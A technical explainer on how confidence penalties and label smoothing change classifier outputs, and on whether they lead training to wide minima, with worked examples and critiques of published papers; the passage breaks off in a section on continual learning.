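# Entropy penalties and label smoothing as ways to reach wide minima

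## What are confident outputs, and what is a wide minimum?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. A language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose classes are the words or word fragments that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the correct class gets a high probability on most training examples. Often that probability ends up very close to 1, and the network then assigns an equally high probability to the wrong class when it misclassifies a new input.

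Two common additions to training discourage confident outputs. The confidence penalty rewards predictions that spread their probability more evenly, and label smoothing replaces the usual all-or-nothing training target with one that gives the other classes a little probability. Several research groups have argued that such penalties help because they lead training to a "wide" minimum, a setting of the weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much.

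### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and rabbits, and for a picture of a cat it produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts "cat" with a confidence (the probability of the predicted class) of 0.665. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

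The label for this picture is the one-hot vector q = (1, 0, 0), with all the probability on the right class. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, compares the prediction with the label:

H(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

With a one-hot label, every term but one is zero, so the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.408. If the picture had shown a rabbit, the same output would have given a loss of −ln 0.090 = 2.41.

Output entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how spread out the prediction is, regardless of the label. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with three classes its maximum is ln 3 = 1.099, when all three are equally likely. For the cat picture it is 0.832. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the first distribution, KL(q‖p) = H(q, p) − H(q). A one-hot label has zero entropy, so the divergence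 from label to prediction equals the cross-entropy, 0.408. The order of the two distributions matters. If u gives each class one third, KL(p‖u) is 0.266 but KL(u‖p) is 0.309. The confidence penalty and label smoothing differ only in this order.

The network already classifies this picture correctly as a cat, but the loss keeps falling if the logits move further apart. The table shows the result of multiplying all three logits by 2 and then by 5.

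| Logits | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408 | 0.832 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.441 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

The prediction is "cat" in every row. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the paper that proposed label smoothing, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit as pₖ − qₖ. In the top row, the derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so a step of gradient descent raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. The derivatives shrink as p approaches q, but they never reach zero, because softmax cannot produce a probability of exactly 1 from finite logits.

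Once the network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the last layer's weights by any number above 1 widens every gap between the right logit and the wrong ones and lowers the total loss, so no finite setting of the weights is best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear classifier is trained on data that a linear boundary can separate, its weights grow without limit. They grow only as the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of the weight vector requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The vector's direction also turns gradually towards the boundary that leaves the largest margin between the classes, which can make long training worthwhile even while the loss on held-out data is rising. The theorem covers deep networks only in a restricted case, but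 Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe the same behaviour in practice in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. After a deep network has classified nearly all its training examples correctly, further reductions in the loss come from higher confidence.

### The loss as a surface

With the training data fixed, the average loss depends only on the weights. If a network had only two weights, we could draw its loss as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Real networks have thousands to many billions of weights, but the same idea applies. Training moves downhill, and a minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower. A minimum is wide (or flat) if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly.

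Once the network fits the data, plain cross-entropy has no minimum, because the loss keeps decreasing slowly as the weights grow. Researchers measure the shape of the loss surface at the point where training stopped, and "minimum" in this literature usually means that point.

The standard tool for measuring the width of a minimum is the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small shift δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

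The width of a minimum can be measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In this report, "sharpness" means this number unless otherwise stated. A second measure is the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. A third, which doesn't require second derivatives, is the average rise in loss when random noise is added to the weights many times. For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in each weight, this average rise is ρ²/2 times the trace, while the worst possible shift of length ρ raises the loss by ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives both formulas in a version that scales the noise to the size of each weight.

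The measures can rank the same two minima differently. For example, if minimum A has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and minimum B has 6 and 6, A is sharper by the largest eigenvalue (10 against 6), but B is sharper by the trace (12 against 10.1). Random noise with ρ = 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.05 at A and 0.06 at B, while the worst shift of length 0.1 raises it by 0.05 at A and 0.03 at B.

Real networks look like an extreme version of A. *Entropy-SGD* (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) computed all the eigenvalues for a small network of about 47,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. About 94% of them were smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, while the largest was almost 40. So a claim that a method "finds flatter minima" means little unless we know which measure of sharpness decreased.

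Some training methods look for wide minima directly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Each update uses one gradient to find the approximate worst point nearby, then computes a second gradient at that point to decide how to move the original weights.

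### Why width seemed to matter

The usual intuition is that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss surface. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss at the old minimum by 0.05 along a direction of curvature 10, but by only 0.0005 along a direction of curvature 0.1. The loss of a network at a wide minimum should therefore rise less on new inputs.

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) makes an older argument based on description length. It defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, so the weights can be specified imprecisely. A weight between −1 and 1 takes 2 bits to specify if an error of ±1/4 does no harm, and 10 bits if the tolerance is ±1/1024. Fewer bits mean a simpler network, and the minimum description length principle holds that simpler models overfit less. The paper's algorithm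 searches for large boxes of tolerable weights. It was tested on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that limit, while ten flat-minimum networks ended at most 0.25 points above it. The networks had 20 hidden units and a squared-error loss, so they were very different from a modern classifier trained with cross-entropy.

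The idea regained attention because of a practical problem. Each training step is computed from a batch of examples, and large batches are easier to spread over many processors, but they tended to produce worse networks. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was high with both batch sizes, but test accuracy was lower with the large batches for all six networks, by between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points. The researchers also searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss, and found that the loss rose roughly 9 to 220 times more after large-batch training. Their explanation was that the noise in small batches moves the weights out of sharp minima, while large batches have too little noise to do so.

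That is a correlation across one training choice, and further results soon cast doubt on the causal explanation. Keskar and colleagues tried remedies such as data augmentation, which recovered some of the lost accuracy but still ended at relatively sharp minima. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later experiments that traced the accuracy drop to large-batch training making fewer weight updates, and removed the drop by adjusting the number of updates.

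Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a network with rectifier units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying the weights going into a layer by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling does change the Hessian, and a suitable choice of the number makes its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. A sharpness figure on its own therefore cannot explain how a network behaves on new data.

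Researchers have since built sharpness measures that such rescaling does not change, but these have not made the link to performance much firmer. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 56 image classifiers of one architecture and found that the correlation between one such measure and test error was close to zero or even negative. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared networks trained from identical starting weights with and without weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero), data augmentation and SAM. The regularised networks often ended at sharper minima, even by measures that rescaling does not change, and still had better accuracy and more trustworthy confidence. None of these regularisers acted on output probabilities, so entropy penalties need to be tested separately.

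### Accuracy on new data, and honest confidence

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. One of the networks of Keskar and colleagues, trained with small batches on the CIFAR-100 collection of small photographs, scored 99.1% on its training set and 63.1% on the test set, a gap of 36 points. (Those researchers use the same phrase for something else, the drop in test accuracy from small to large batches.)

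Calibration concerns the probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if, among 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 turn out right. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

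ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model makes five predictions, which are grouped by confidence into bins of width 0.2. Three predictions, with confidences 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, fall in one bin, and two of them are right. The bin's average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.667, a difference of 0.233. The other two, with confidences 0.60 and 0.50, share another bin, and one is right, so the difference is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. The ECE weights each difference by the bin's share of the predictions, which gives 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.05 = 0.16.

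Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer network through a stretch of training on CIFAR-100. Its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its predicted probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on the test set.

They also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T fitted on held-out data after training. In the table above, T = 2 turns the second row back into the first, lowering confidence from 0.867 to 0.665 while the answer stays "cat". Because T never changes which logit is largest, accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that temperature scaling removes differences in overall confidence between models, which can hide other differences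 in their calibration. This makes it the natural baseline for any training penalty that is supposed to improve calibration.

The argument that entropy penalties work by reaching wide minima consists of three linked claims. The first is that penalising confident outputs lowers confidence, which is nearly true by construction, at least on the training data. The second is that lower confidence widens the minimum. This is far from obvious, and *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) gives a reason to expect the reverse, since Hessian measures of sharpness tend to shrink as the weights grow and the loss approaches zero. The third is that a wider minimum improves generalisation and calibration.

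## How do the penalties change what a network learns to output?

How far a penalty lowers confidence depends heavily on its formula and strength. With ten classes and the usual setting of label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.91. For two settings of the confidence penalty that did best in published experiments, that probability is 0.9996 and 0.48.

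### The two losses

Label smoothing, as *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* defines it, keeps the cross-entropy loss but replaces the one-hot label q with

q′ₖ = (1 − ε) qₖ + ε/K

where K is the number of classes and ε is a small number, 0.1 in that paper. With ten classes, the labelled class gets 0.91 (0.9 plus its own share of the remaining 0.1) and every other class gets 0.01.

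Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the new loss splits into two parts. If u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K, then

H(q′, p) = (1 − ε) H(q, p) + ε H(u, p)

The last term, H(u, p), equals KL(u‖p) plus the constant ln K. Dropping the constant and dividing by 1 − ε gives the loss in a form that is easier to compare:

Label smoothing: H(q, p) + [ε/(1 − ε)] · KL(u‖p)

For ε = 0.1 the weight on the divergence is 0.111.

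*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* mentions negative entropy as another way to measure how far a prediction is from uniform, but its experiments did not include it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tried it on six benchmarks. They borrowed the idea from reinforcement learning, where a bonus for high entropy keeps a system exploring. Their confidence penalty leaves the label alone and subtracts a multiple of the output entropy, H(q, p) − βH(p). Because KL(p‖u) = ln K − H(p), this is the same, up to a constant, as

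Confidence penalty: H(q, p) + β · KL(p‖u)

So both methods add a divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution, in opposite directions.

The original paper's formula for label smoothing has a minus sign in front of KL(u‖p). It should be a plus, as in *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020). With a minus, the term would favor predictions far from uniform. That is negative label smoothing, a different method that lowers output entropy, as *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) explains.

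The table applies the losses to the three sets of logits for the cat picture, with three classes.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.408 | 0.508 | 0.324 | −0.425 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.143 | 0.343 | 0.099 | −0.298 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.003 | −0.034 |

Unlike plain cross-entropy, label smoothing is lowest in the middle row, and the most confident prediction costs about as much as the least confident one. The confidence penalty with β = 0.1 still favours the most confident row, but with β = 1 the order reverses. (The negative values come from dropping the constant and have no effect on training.)

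### What each direction penalises

KL(u‖p) averages −ln pₖ over all the classes with equal weight, so a single class with a probability near zero can make it very large. KL(p‖u) weights each class by its predicted probability, so such a class contributes almost nothing, and the divergence never exceeds ln K.

Suppose a ten-class network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. KL(u‖p), the label smoothing term, is 1.85, and KL(p‖u), the confidence penalty term, is 1.80. If the network cuts the probability of each wrong class to one in a million, KL(u‖p) rises to 10.13, while KL(p‖u) rises only to 2.30, its maximum. If the network instead splits its probability evenly between two classes and gives the other eight zero, KL(p‖u) is only 1.61 because the prediction is fairly uncertain, but KL(u‖p) is infinite.

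Label smoothing penalises a network for giving any class a probability near zero, while the confidence penalty penalises it for concentrating probability on a few classes. Both can lead the network to assign probability to classes that are never correct. With either method, Pereyra and colleagues had to mask a character-level speech recogniser's outputs for symbols that never occur as labels, such as the start-of-sequence marker.

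### How hard each penalty pushes on the logits

The derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − q′ₖ. Compared with a hard label, smoothing adds ε(1 − 1/K) to the derivative for the labelled class and subtracts ε/K from each of the others, whatever the network currently predicts. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) shows the same thing by writing the loss in terms of the margins Mᵢ, the amounts by which the labelled logit exceeds each of the others:

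H(q′, p) = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Mᵢ)) + (ε/K) Σᵢ Mᵢ

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which flattens out as the margins grow. The second grows linearly with the margins, so beyond some point larger margins increase the total loss.

The entropy behaves differently. Pereyra and colleagues give its derivative as

∂H/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (−ln pᵢ − H(p))

−ln pᵢ is often called the surprise of class i, and H(p) is the average surprise. A gradient step that raises the entropy therefore lowers the logits of classes that are less surprising than average and raises the rest. Each change is scaled by pᵢ, so the logits of very improbable classes barely move.

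For the cat picture, the confidence penalty with β = 1 pushes the cat logit down with a strength of 0.283 in the top row of the table and 0.034 in the bottom row. Label smoothing pushes it down with a strength of 0.067 in every row. Cross-entropy pushes it up, with a strength that shrinks from 0.335 in the top row to 0.007 in the bottom row, where label smoothing is ten times as strong. With β = 0.1, the confidence penalty has only half the strength needed to balance cross-entropy in the bottom row, which is why its column is still falling there.

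Label smoothing's constant push lowers the labelled logit even when the network gets an example wrong and another logit is higher. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "error amplification" in *MaxSup*. The name is a little strong, because training still corrects the mistake, only more slowly. If a ten-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.2, label smoothing changes the derivative for that logit from −0.80 to −0.71, which slows the correction by about a tenth.

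They tested the idea by splitting the smoothing term into its parts and training an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 74.21% without smoothing and 75.91% with it. The part that acts on logits below the labelled one gave 75.98% on its own, and the part that acts on higher logits gave 73.63%. Their replacement, which penalises the highest logit instead of the labelled one, reached 76.12%. The drop from 74.21% to 73.63% suggests that the second part lowers accuracy when used alone. But removing it from label smoothing gained only 0.07 points, and that comparison also changed the weighting of the remaining terms.

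### The best output for a single example

If a network could output any logits for one training example with ten classes, which logits would minimize each loss?

With a hard label, no finite logits minimize the cross-entropy. With label smoothing, cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, which here is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The labelled class's logit is then higher than each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. The loss at this point is 0.50, which is the entropy of the target and the lowest loss any network can reach.

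For the confidence penalty we need a short derivation. The loss is convex in the probabilities, so it has a single minimum, and by symmetry all the wrong classes share the same probability there. Call the labelled class's probability p and the logit gap g. The derivative of the loss with respect to the labelled logit is

−(1 − p) + βp(ln p + H)

When the wrong classes are equal, ln p + H simplifies to (1 − p)g. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling 1 − p leaves

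g = 1/(βp)

The softmax function supplies a second equation, g = ln(9p/(1 − p)). Solving the two together gives the values in the table.

| Loss | Probability of labelled class | Each other class | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | approaches 1 | approaches 0 | unbounded |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.058 | 2.1 |

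A confidence penalty with β of about 0.24 would have the same best output as label smoothing with ε = 0.1. When the strengths match in this way, the direction of the divergence does not affect the final output for an example that the network can fit perfectly. The direction still matters during training and for examples that the network cannot fit.

With either penalty, the loss reaches its minimum at finite logits. This does not determine whether the loss is flatter in the weights around that minimum.

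Real networks end up near these values. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses a slightly different target that divides ε among the wrong classes only. For 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the best gap is then about 9.1. The paper compares two ImageNet classifiers, one trained with smoothing and one without, by measuring the gap between the top logit and the average of the rest on held-out images. With smoothing, the gaps centred on the predicted value and fewer were extreme.

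Pereyra and colleagues found that label smoothing did best with ε = 0.1 on almost every task, but the best strength β for the entropy penalty varied in a way that is harder to explain. It was 1.0 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Both have ten classes, so the ideal output gives the correct class a probability of 0.48 on MNIST and 0.9996 on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 value is hardly a restriction. (For CIFAR-10, 0.1 was the smallest value they tried, so the true best may be smaller.) On the Penn Treebank, a language modelling benchmark with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the best β was 2.0. By the same derivation, the ideal output for a single example would then give the correct next word a probability of only about 0.07. Any benefit from the penalty on these three tasks therefore can't have come from one particular level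 of confidence.

### Penalising only late, or only extreme, confidence

A constant penalty acts from the first training step, when the outputs are already close to uniform. Pereyra and colleagues argue that this suits reinforcement learning, where the network might otherwise settle on one course of action too early. In supervised learning, the network should usually learn quickly at first and needs protection against overfitting only near the end. They suggest annealing the penalty by starting with a small β and raising it during training.

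Their other suggestion is a threshold Γ, so that only predictions with an entropy below Γ incur a cost:

H(q, p) + β max(0, Γ − H(p))

(The paper again prints a minus sign instead of a plus, which would reward low entropy.) A threshold also changes the best output. With ten classes and Γ = 0.50, the penalty switches on when the labelled class's probability passes 0.91. Any β above 0.24 keeps it from rising further, so at β = 1 the best probability is 0.91, instead of 0.48 without the threshold. In early experiments the threshold sped up convergence but added a second number to tune. For most tasks the version without it did about as well and was used instead.

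In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) reached a similar device by starting from label smoothing. They show that KL(u‖p) is always within ln K of the average distance between the highest logit and all the logits. Label smoothing is therefore close to a linear penalty on these distances. However small the distances already are, it keeps pulling the logits towards equality, where the prediction carries no information. Their loss penalises only distances above a chosen margin. They describe the confidence penalty in the same terms, but the fit is poor when the logits are far apart, because KL(p‖u) levels off at ln K while a linear penalty keeps growing.

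### A family that joins the two

Meister and colleagues constructed a family of penalties with label smoothing at one end and the confidence penalty at the other. One mixes the uniform distribution and the prediction in the proportions 1 − α and α, and compares the entropy of the mixture with the weighted average of the two separate entropies:

J_α = [H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1 − α))

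The mixture always has at least as much entropy as the average, and the two are equal only if the prediction is uniform. J_α becomes the confidence penalty, KL(p‖u), as α approaches 0, and label smoothing, KL(u‖p), as α approaches 1. Label smoothing is the only penalty in this family that becomes infinite when some class has zero probability.

They trained translation systems with many combinations of α and strength. To check the point about ruled-out classes, they compared models with nearly the same average entropy and measured the share of the vocabulary that received a probability below e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. This share was 54% with the confidence penalty and 38% with label smoothing. So the direction of the divergence does affect what trained networks output, though a softmax never gives any word a probability of exactly zero.

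The strength of the penalty affected how spread out the outputs became more than its direction did. On one German-to-English task, output entropy was 10% of its maximum without a penalty and 18% with label smoothing at ε = 0.1. After tuning for the best translations, it was 40% with label smoothing and 81% with the confidence penalty, and the two systems translated about equally well. Penalties close to the confidence penalty also gave good results over a wider range of strengths, so they are easier to tune.

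Some losses raise output entropy without containing an explicit entropy term. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

−(1 − p)^γ ln p

where p is the probability of the labelled class. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, prove that for γ ≥ 1 this is never smaller than the cross-entropy minus γ times the output entropy, which is a confidence penalty with β = γ. But a bound does not make two losses equivalent. With one-hot labels, focal loss is still lowest when p reaches 1, so the best logit gap remains unbounded.

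Focal loss slows the network's approach to full confidence. By the formula for its gradient, γ = 2 cuts the gradient of an example with p = 0.9 to 3% of its cross-entropy value, and raises it by 22% for an example with p = 0.1. An entropy term can also appear in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to match the probabilities of a larger one. Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, show that softening only the larger network's probabilities is equivalent to standard distillation plus a reward for Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy.

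### Smoothing labels is not the same as flipping them

Occasionally giving a network wrong labels can also make it less confident. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) does this by replacing an example's label, with a small probability each time the example comes up in training, with one drawn at random from all the classes. With ten classes and a probability of 0.1, the example keeps its original label 91% of the time and gets each other class 1% of the time. The average target equals the smoothed label, and since cross-entropy is linear in the target, the average gradient is the same as with label smoothing.

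The individual steps are very different. Suppose the network predicts 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. Under label smoothing the gradient is zero, and if every example is in this state, training stops. Under flipping, the derivative for the labelled logit is usually −0.09, but it is +0.91 when a wrong label is drawn. These average to zero, but the weights keep changing.

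Xie and colleagues compared smoothed labels with flipped labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a small network. Flipped labels gave clearly better accuracy than ordinary training, while smoothed labels gave nearly the same accuracy, so the noise evidently has an effect beyond that of the average target. The ranking doesn't always hold, since Pereyra and colleagues found smoothing somewhat better than random labels for language modelling.

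Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied training in which every step adds fresh noise to the labels. They proved that the weights drift towards points that balance the training loss against a penalty on curvature. For small learning rates, this penalty is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. It grows with the learning rate and the variance of the noise, and shrinks with the batch size. The main theorem covers regression with a squared loss, and they extend it to classification. The result shows that a change to the labels can lead to flatter minima, but the flattening comes entirely from the randomness of the noise. Label smoothing replaces the random labels with their average, so the theorem gives no reason to expect flatter minima from it.

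## Who argued that these penalties widen minima, and on what evidence?

Two papers argue that entropy penalties lead to wide minima. One, from 2017, is about networks that train each other, and the other, from 2020, is about networks that learn tasks in sequence. Both support the argument by citing Pereyra and colleagues, who did not measure flatness or mention wide minima in their paper.

### What the first confidence penalty paper measured

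Pereyra and colleagues' only evidence about the loss surface is a plot of the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) during training on MNIST. Networks with label smoothing or the confidence penalty had smaller gradient norms than networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, or with no regularisation. They suggest this is because confident mistakes produce large gradients and the penalties discourage such mistakes.

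A gradient norm measures slope, and the slope at one point does not determine the curvature. If the loss depends on one weight w as ½aw², its slope is aw and its curvature is a. A slope of 0.1 could come from a curvature of 1 at w = 0.1 or 100 at w = 0.001.

Their own case for output penalties is based on what the network computes. A network that gives a photo of a BMW a small chance of being an Audi and almost no chance of being a carrot has learned something useful, even though both answers are wrong. They see an advantage in penalizing probabilities because the penalty does not depend on how the weights represent the function. Flatness does depend on this, as Dinh and colleagues showed by rescaling layers, so the original motivation fits poorly with the later argument.

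### Local entropy and output entropy

The link to flatness came through a different use of the word "entropy". The Entropy-SGD method of Chaudhari and colleagues looks for wide minima by maximising a quantity called local entropy. For a network with weights w and training loss f, it is

F(w, γ) = ln ∫ exp(−f(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

The integral runs over every setting w′ of the weights. A setting contributes a lot if its loss is low and it lies close to w, and γ determines how close it has to be. Local entropy is therefore high at points surrounded by a large volume of low-loss settings. If γ is very large, only w itself counts and the method just minimises the ordinary loss. If γ is very small, local entropy is almost the same everywhere.

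The integral has a simple answer for a network with one weight and a quadratic loss. At a minimum with loss f₀ and curvature a,

F = −f₀ + ½ ln(2π/(a + γ))

When γ = 1, a sharp minimum with zero loss and curvature 99 has a local entropy of −1.38. A wide minimum with a loss of 0.5 and curvature 3 has a local entropy of −0.27, so Entropy-SGD favors the wide minimum despite its higher loss.

To increase local entropy, the algorithm runs a short inner loop of 5 to 20 noisy gradient steps around the current weights. The average of the weights over these steps estimates the centre of the nearby low-loss region, and the outer loop then moves the current weights towards it.

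Output entropy, by contrast, depends only on the predicted probabilities. The rescaling of Dinh and colleagues leaves every prediction, and therefore the output entropy, unchanged, but it changes the curvature and generally the local entropy too.

Entropy-SGD's results don't suggest that networks at wide minima have uncertain outputs either. Its test error was about the same as with ordinary training (7.81% against 7.71% on CIFAR-10, for example), but its cross-entropy on the training set was always lower. Lower cross-entropy means higher probabilities for the correct training labels, whereas an output penalty limits those probabilities.

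Chaudhari and colleagues also prove a bound under which Entropy-SGD generalises better than ordinary training. The proof assumes that the Hessian has no eigenvalues near zero, which they call unrealistic because almost all the eigenvalues they computed were near zero.

### Networks that teach each other

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, brought the two entropies together. They train two networks on the same task from different starting weights. Each network learns from the labels and also tries to match the other's predictions. With p₁ and p₂ for the two predictions, the losses are

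Network 1: H(q, p₁) + KL(p₂‖p₁)

Network 2: H(q, p₂) + KL(p₁‖p₂)

The extra term resembles label smoothing, with the other network's prediction in place of the uniform distribution. It heavily penalizes a network for giving a class almost no probability when its partner gives that class a noticeable probability. Unlike label smoothing, mutual learning sets no limit on confidence. Both networks' losses reach zero when both give the labelled class a probability of 1, so the method can only slow their approach to full confidence.

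Mutual learning improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 for every pair of networks tested. The table gives the gains in percentage points, computed from the published accuracies. The 2017 preprint lists the first gain as 1.20, but its accuracies give 2.20. The networks range in size from ResNet-32, with 0.5 million weights, to WRN-28-10, with 36.5 million.

| Pair | First network: alone, paired | Gain | Second network: alone, paired | Gain |
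|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 and ResNet-32 | 68.99, 71.19 | 2.20 | 68.99, 70.75 | 1.76 |
| WRN-28-10 and ResNet-32 | 78.69, 78.96 | 0.27 | 68.99, 70.73 | 1.74 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-32 | 73.65, 76.13 | 2.48 | 68.99, 71.10 | 2.11 |
| MobileNet and MobileNet | 73.65, 76.21 | 2.56 | 73.65, 76.10 | 2.45 |
| WRN-28-10 and MobileNet | 78.69, 80.28 | 1.59 | 73.65, 77.39 | 3.74 |
| WRN-28-10 and WRN-28-10 | 78.69, 80.28 | 1.59 | 78.69, 80.08 | 1.39 |

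Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that matching a partner raises output entropy, and that training finds wider minima when it favours "solutions with higher posterior entropy" (that is, output entropy). They cite Entropy-SGD and Pereyra and colleagues, but neither paper supports the claim that higher output entropy leads to wider minima. Entropy-SGD is about volume in weight space, and Pereyra and colleagues do not discuss width.

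They also measured the average output entropy of a ResNet-32 on the CIFAR-100 training images, which was 1.71 after mutual learning and 0.26 after ordinary training, out of a possible 4.61. When they added Gaussian noise to every weight of a trained MobileNet, the training loss rose much less after mutual learning than after ordinary training. They took this as a sign of a much wider minimum, but noise of a fixed size also disturbs a network less if its weights are larger.

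These two measurements come from different architectures, and it's doubtful that the second network had high output entropy at all. With 100 classes, an average entropy of 1.71 requires the labelled class to have an average probability of 0.75 or less, which means a training loss of at least 0.29. However, the paper describes the MobileNets' training loss as minimal and equally low with both methods. If that loss was close to zero, both MobileNets gave nearly all their probability to the correct class, so both had an output entropy near zero and the difference in robustness must have come from something else.

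A further experiment seems to favour the entropy explanation. With more than two networks, each can match the others separately or match the average of their predictions. Matching the average gave worse results on Market-1501, a collection of photographs for recognising the same pedestrian in different camera views. It also gave a lower average entropy (0.16 against 0.28), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy targets lead to better solutions.

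But as the paper writes them, the two methods are mathematically the same. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so matching several predictions separately gives a network the same gradient as matching their average. The difference in results must have come from something other than the formulas, perhaps an implementation detail or chance.

The paper also includes an "entropy" baseline on Market-1501. The baseline's mean average precision, a score for ranking the right photographs first, was 50.9, compared with 50.2 for ordinary training and 54.7 for mutual learning. The paper calls this baseline entropy regularisation but cites Entropy-SGD for it, so it isn't clear which of the two entropies it raised. In either case, raising entropy alone improved the score much less than mutual learning did.

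### Learning tasks in sequence

The most detailed case for the wide-minimum argument comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another. Training on a new task usually damages performance on earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights would prevent this, but the network could then learn nothing new. Researchers call the ability to keep old skills "stability" and the ability to learn new ones "plasticity".

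One family of methods estimates how important each weight was for the earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. Cha, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *CPR*, add a confidence penalty to such methods. CPR stands for classifier-projection regularisation, and the loss for each new task has three terms:

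H(q, p) + β · KL(p‖u) + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

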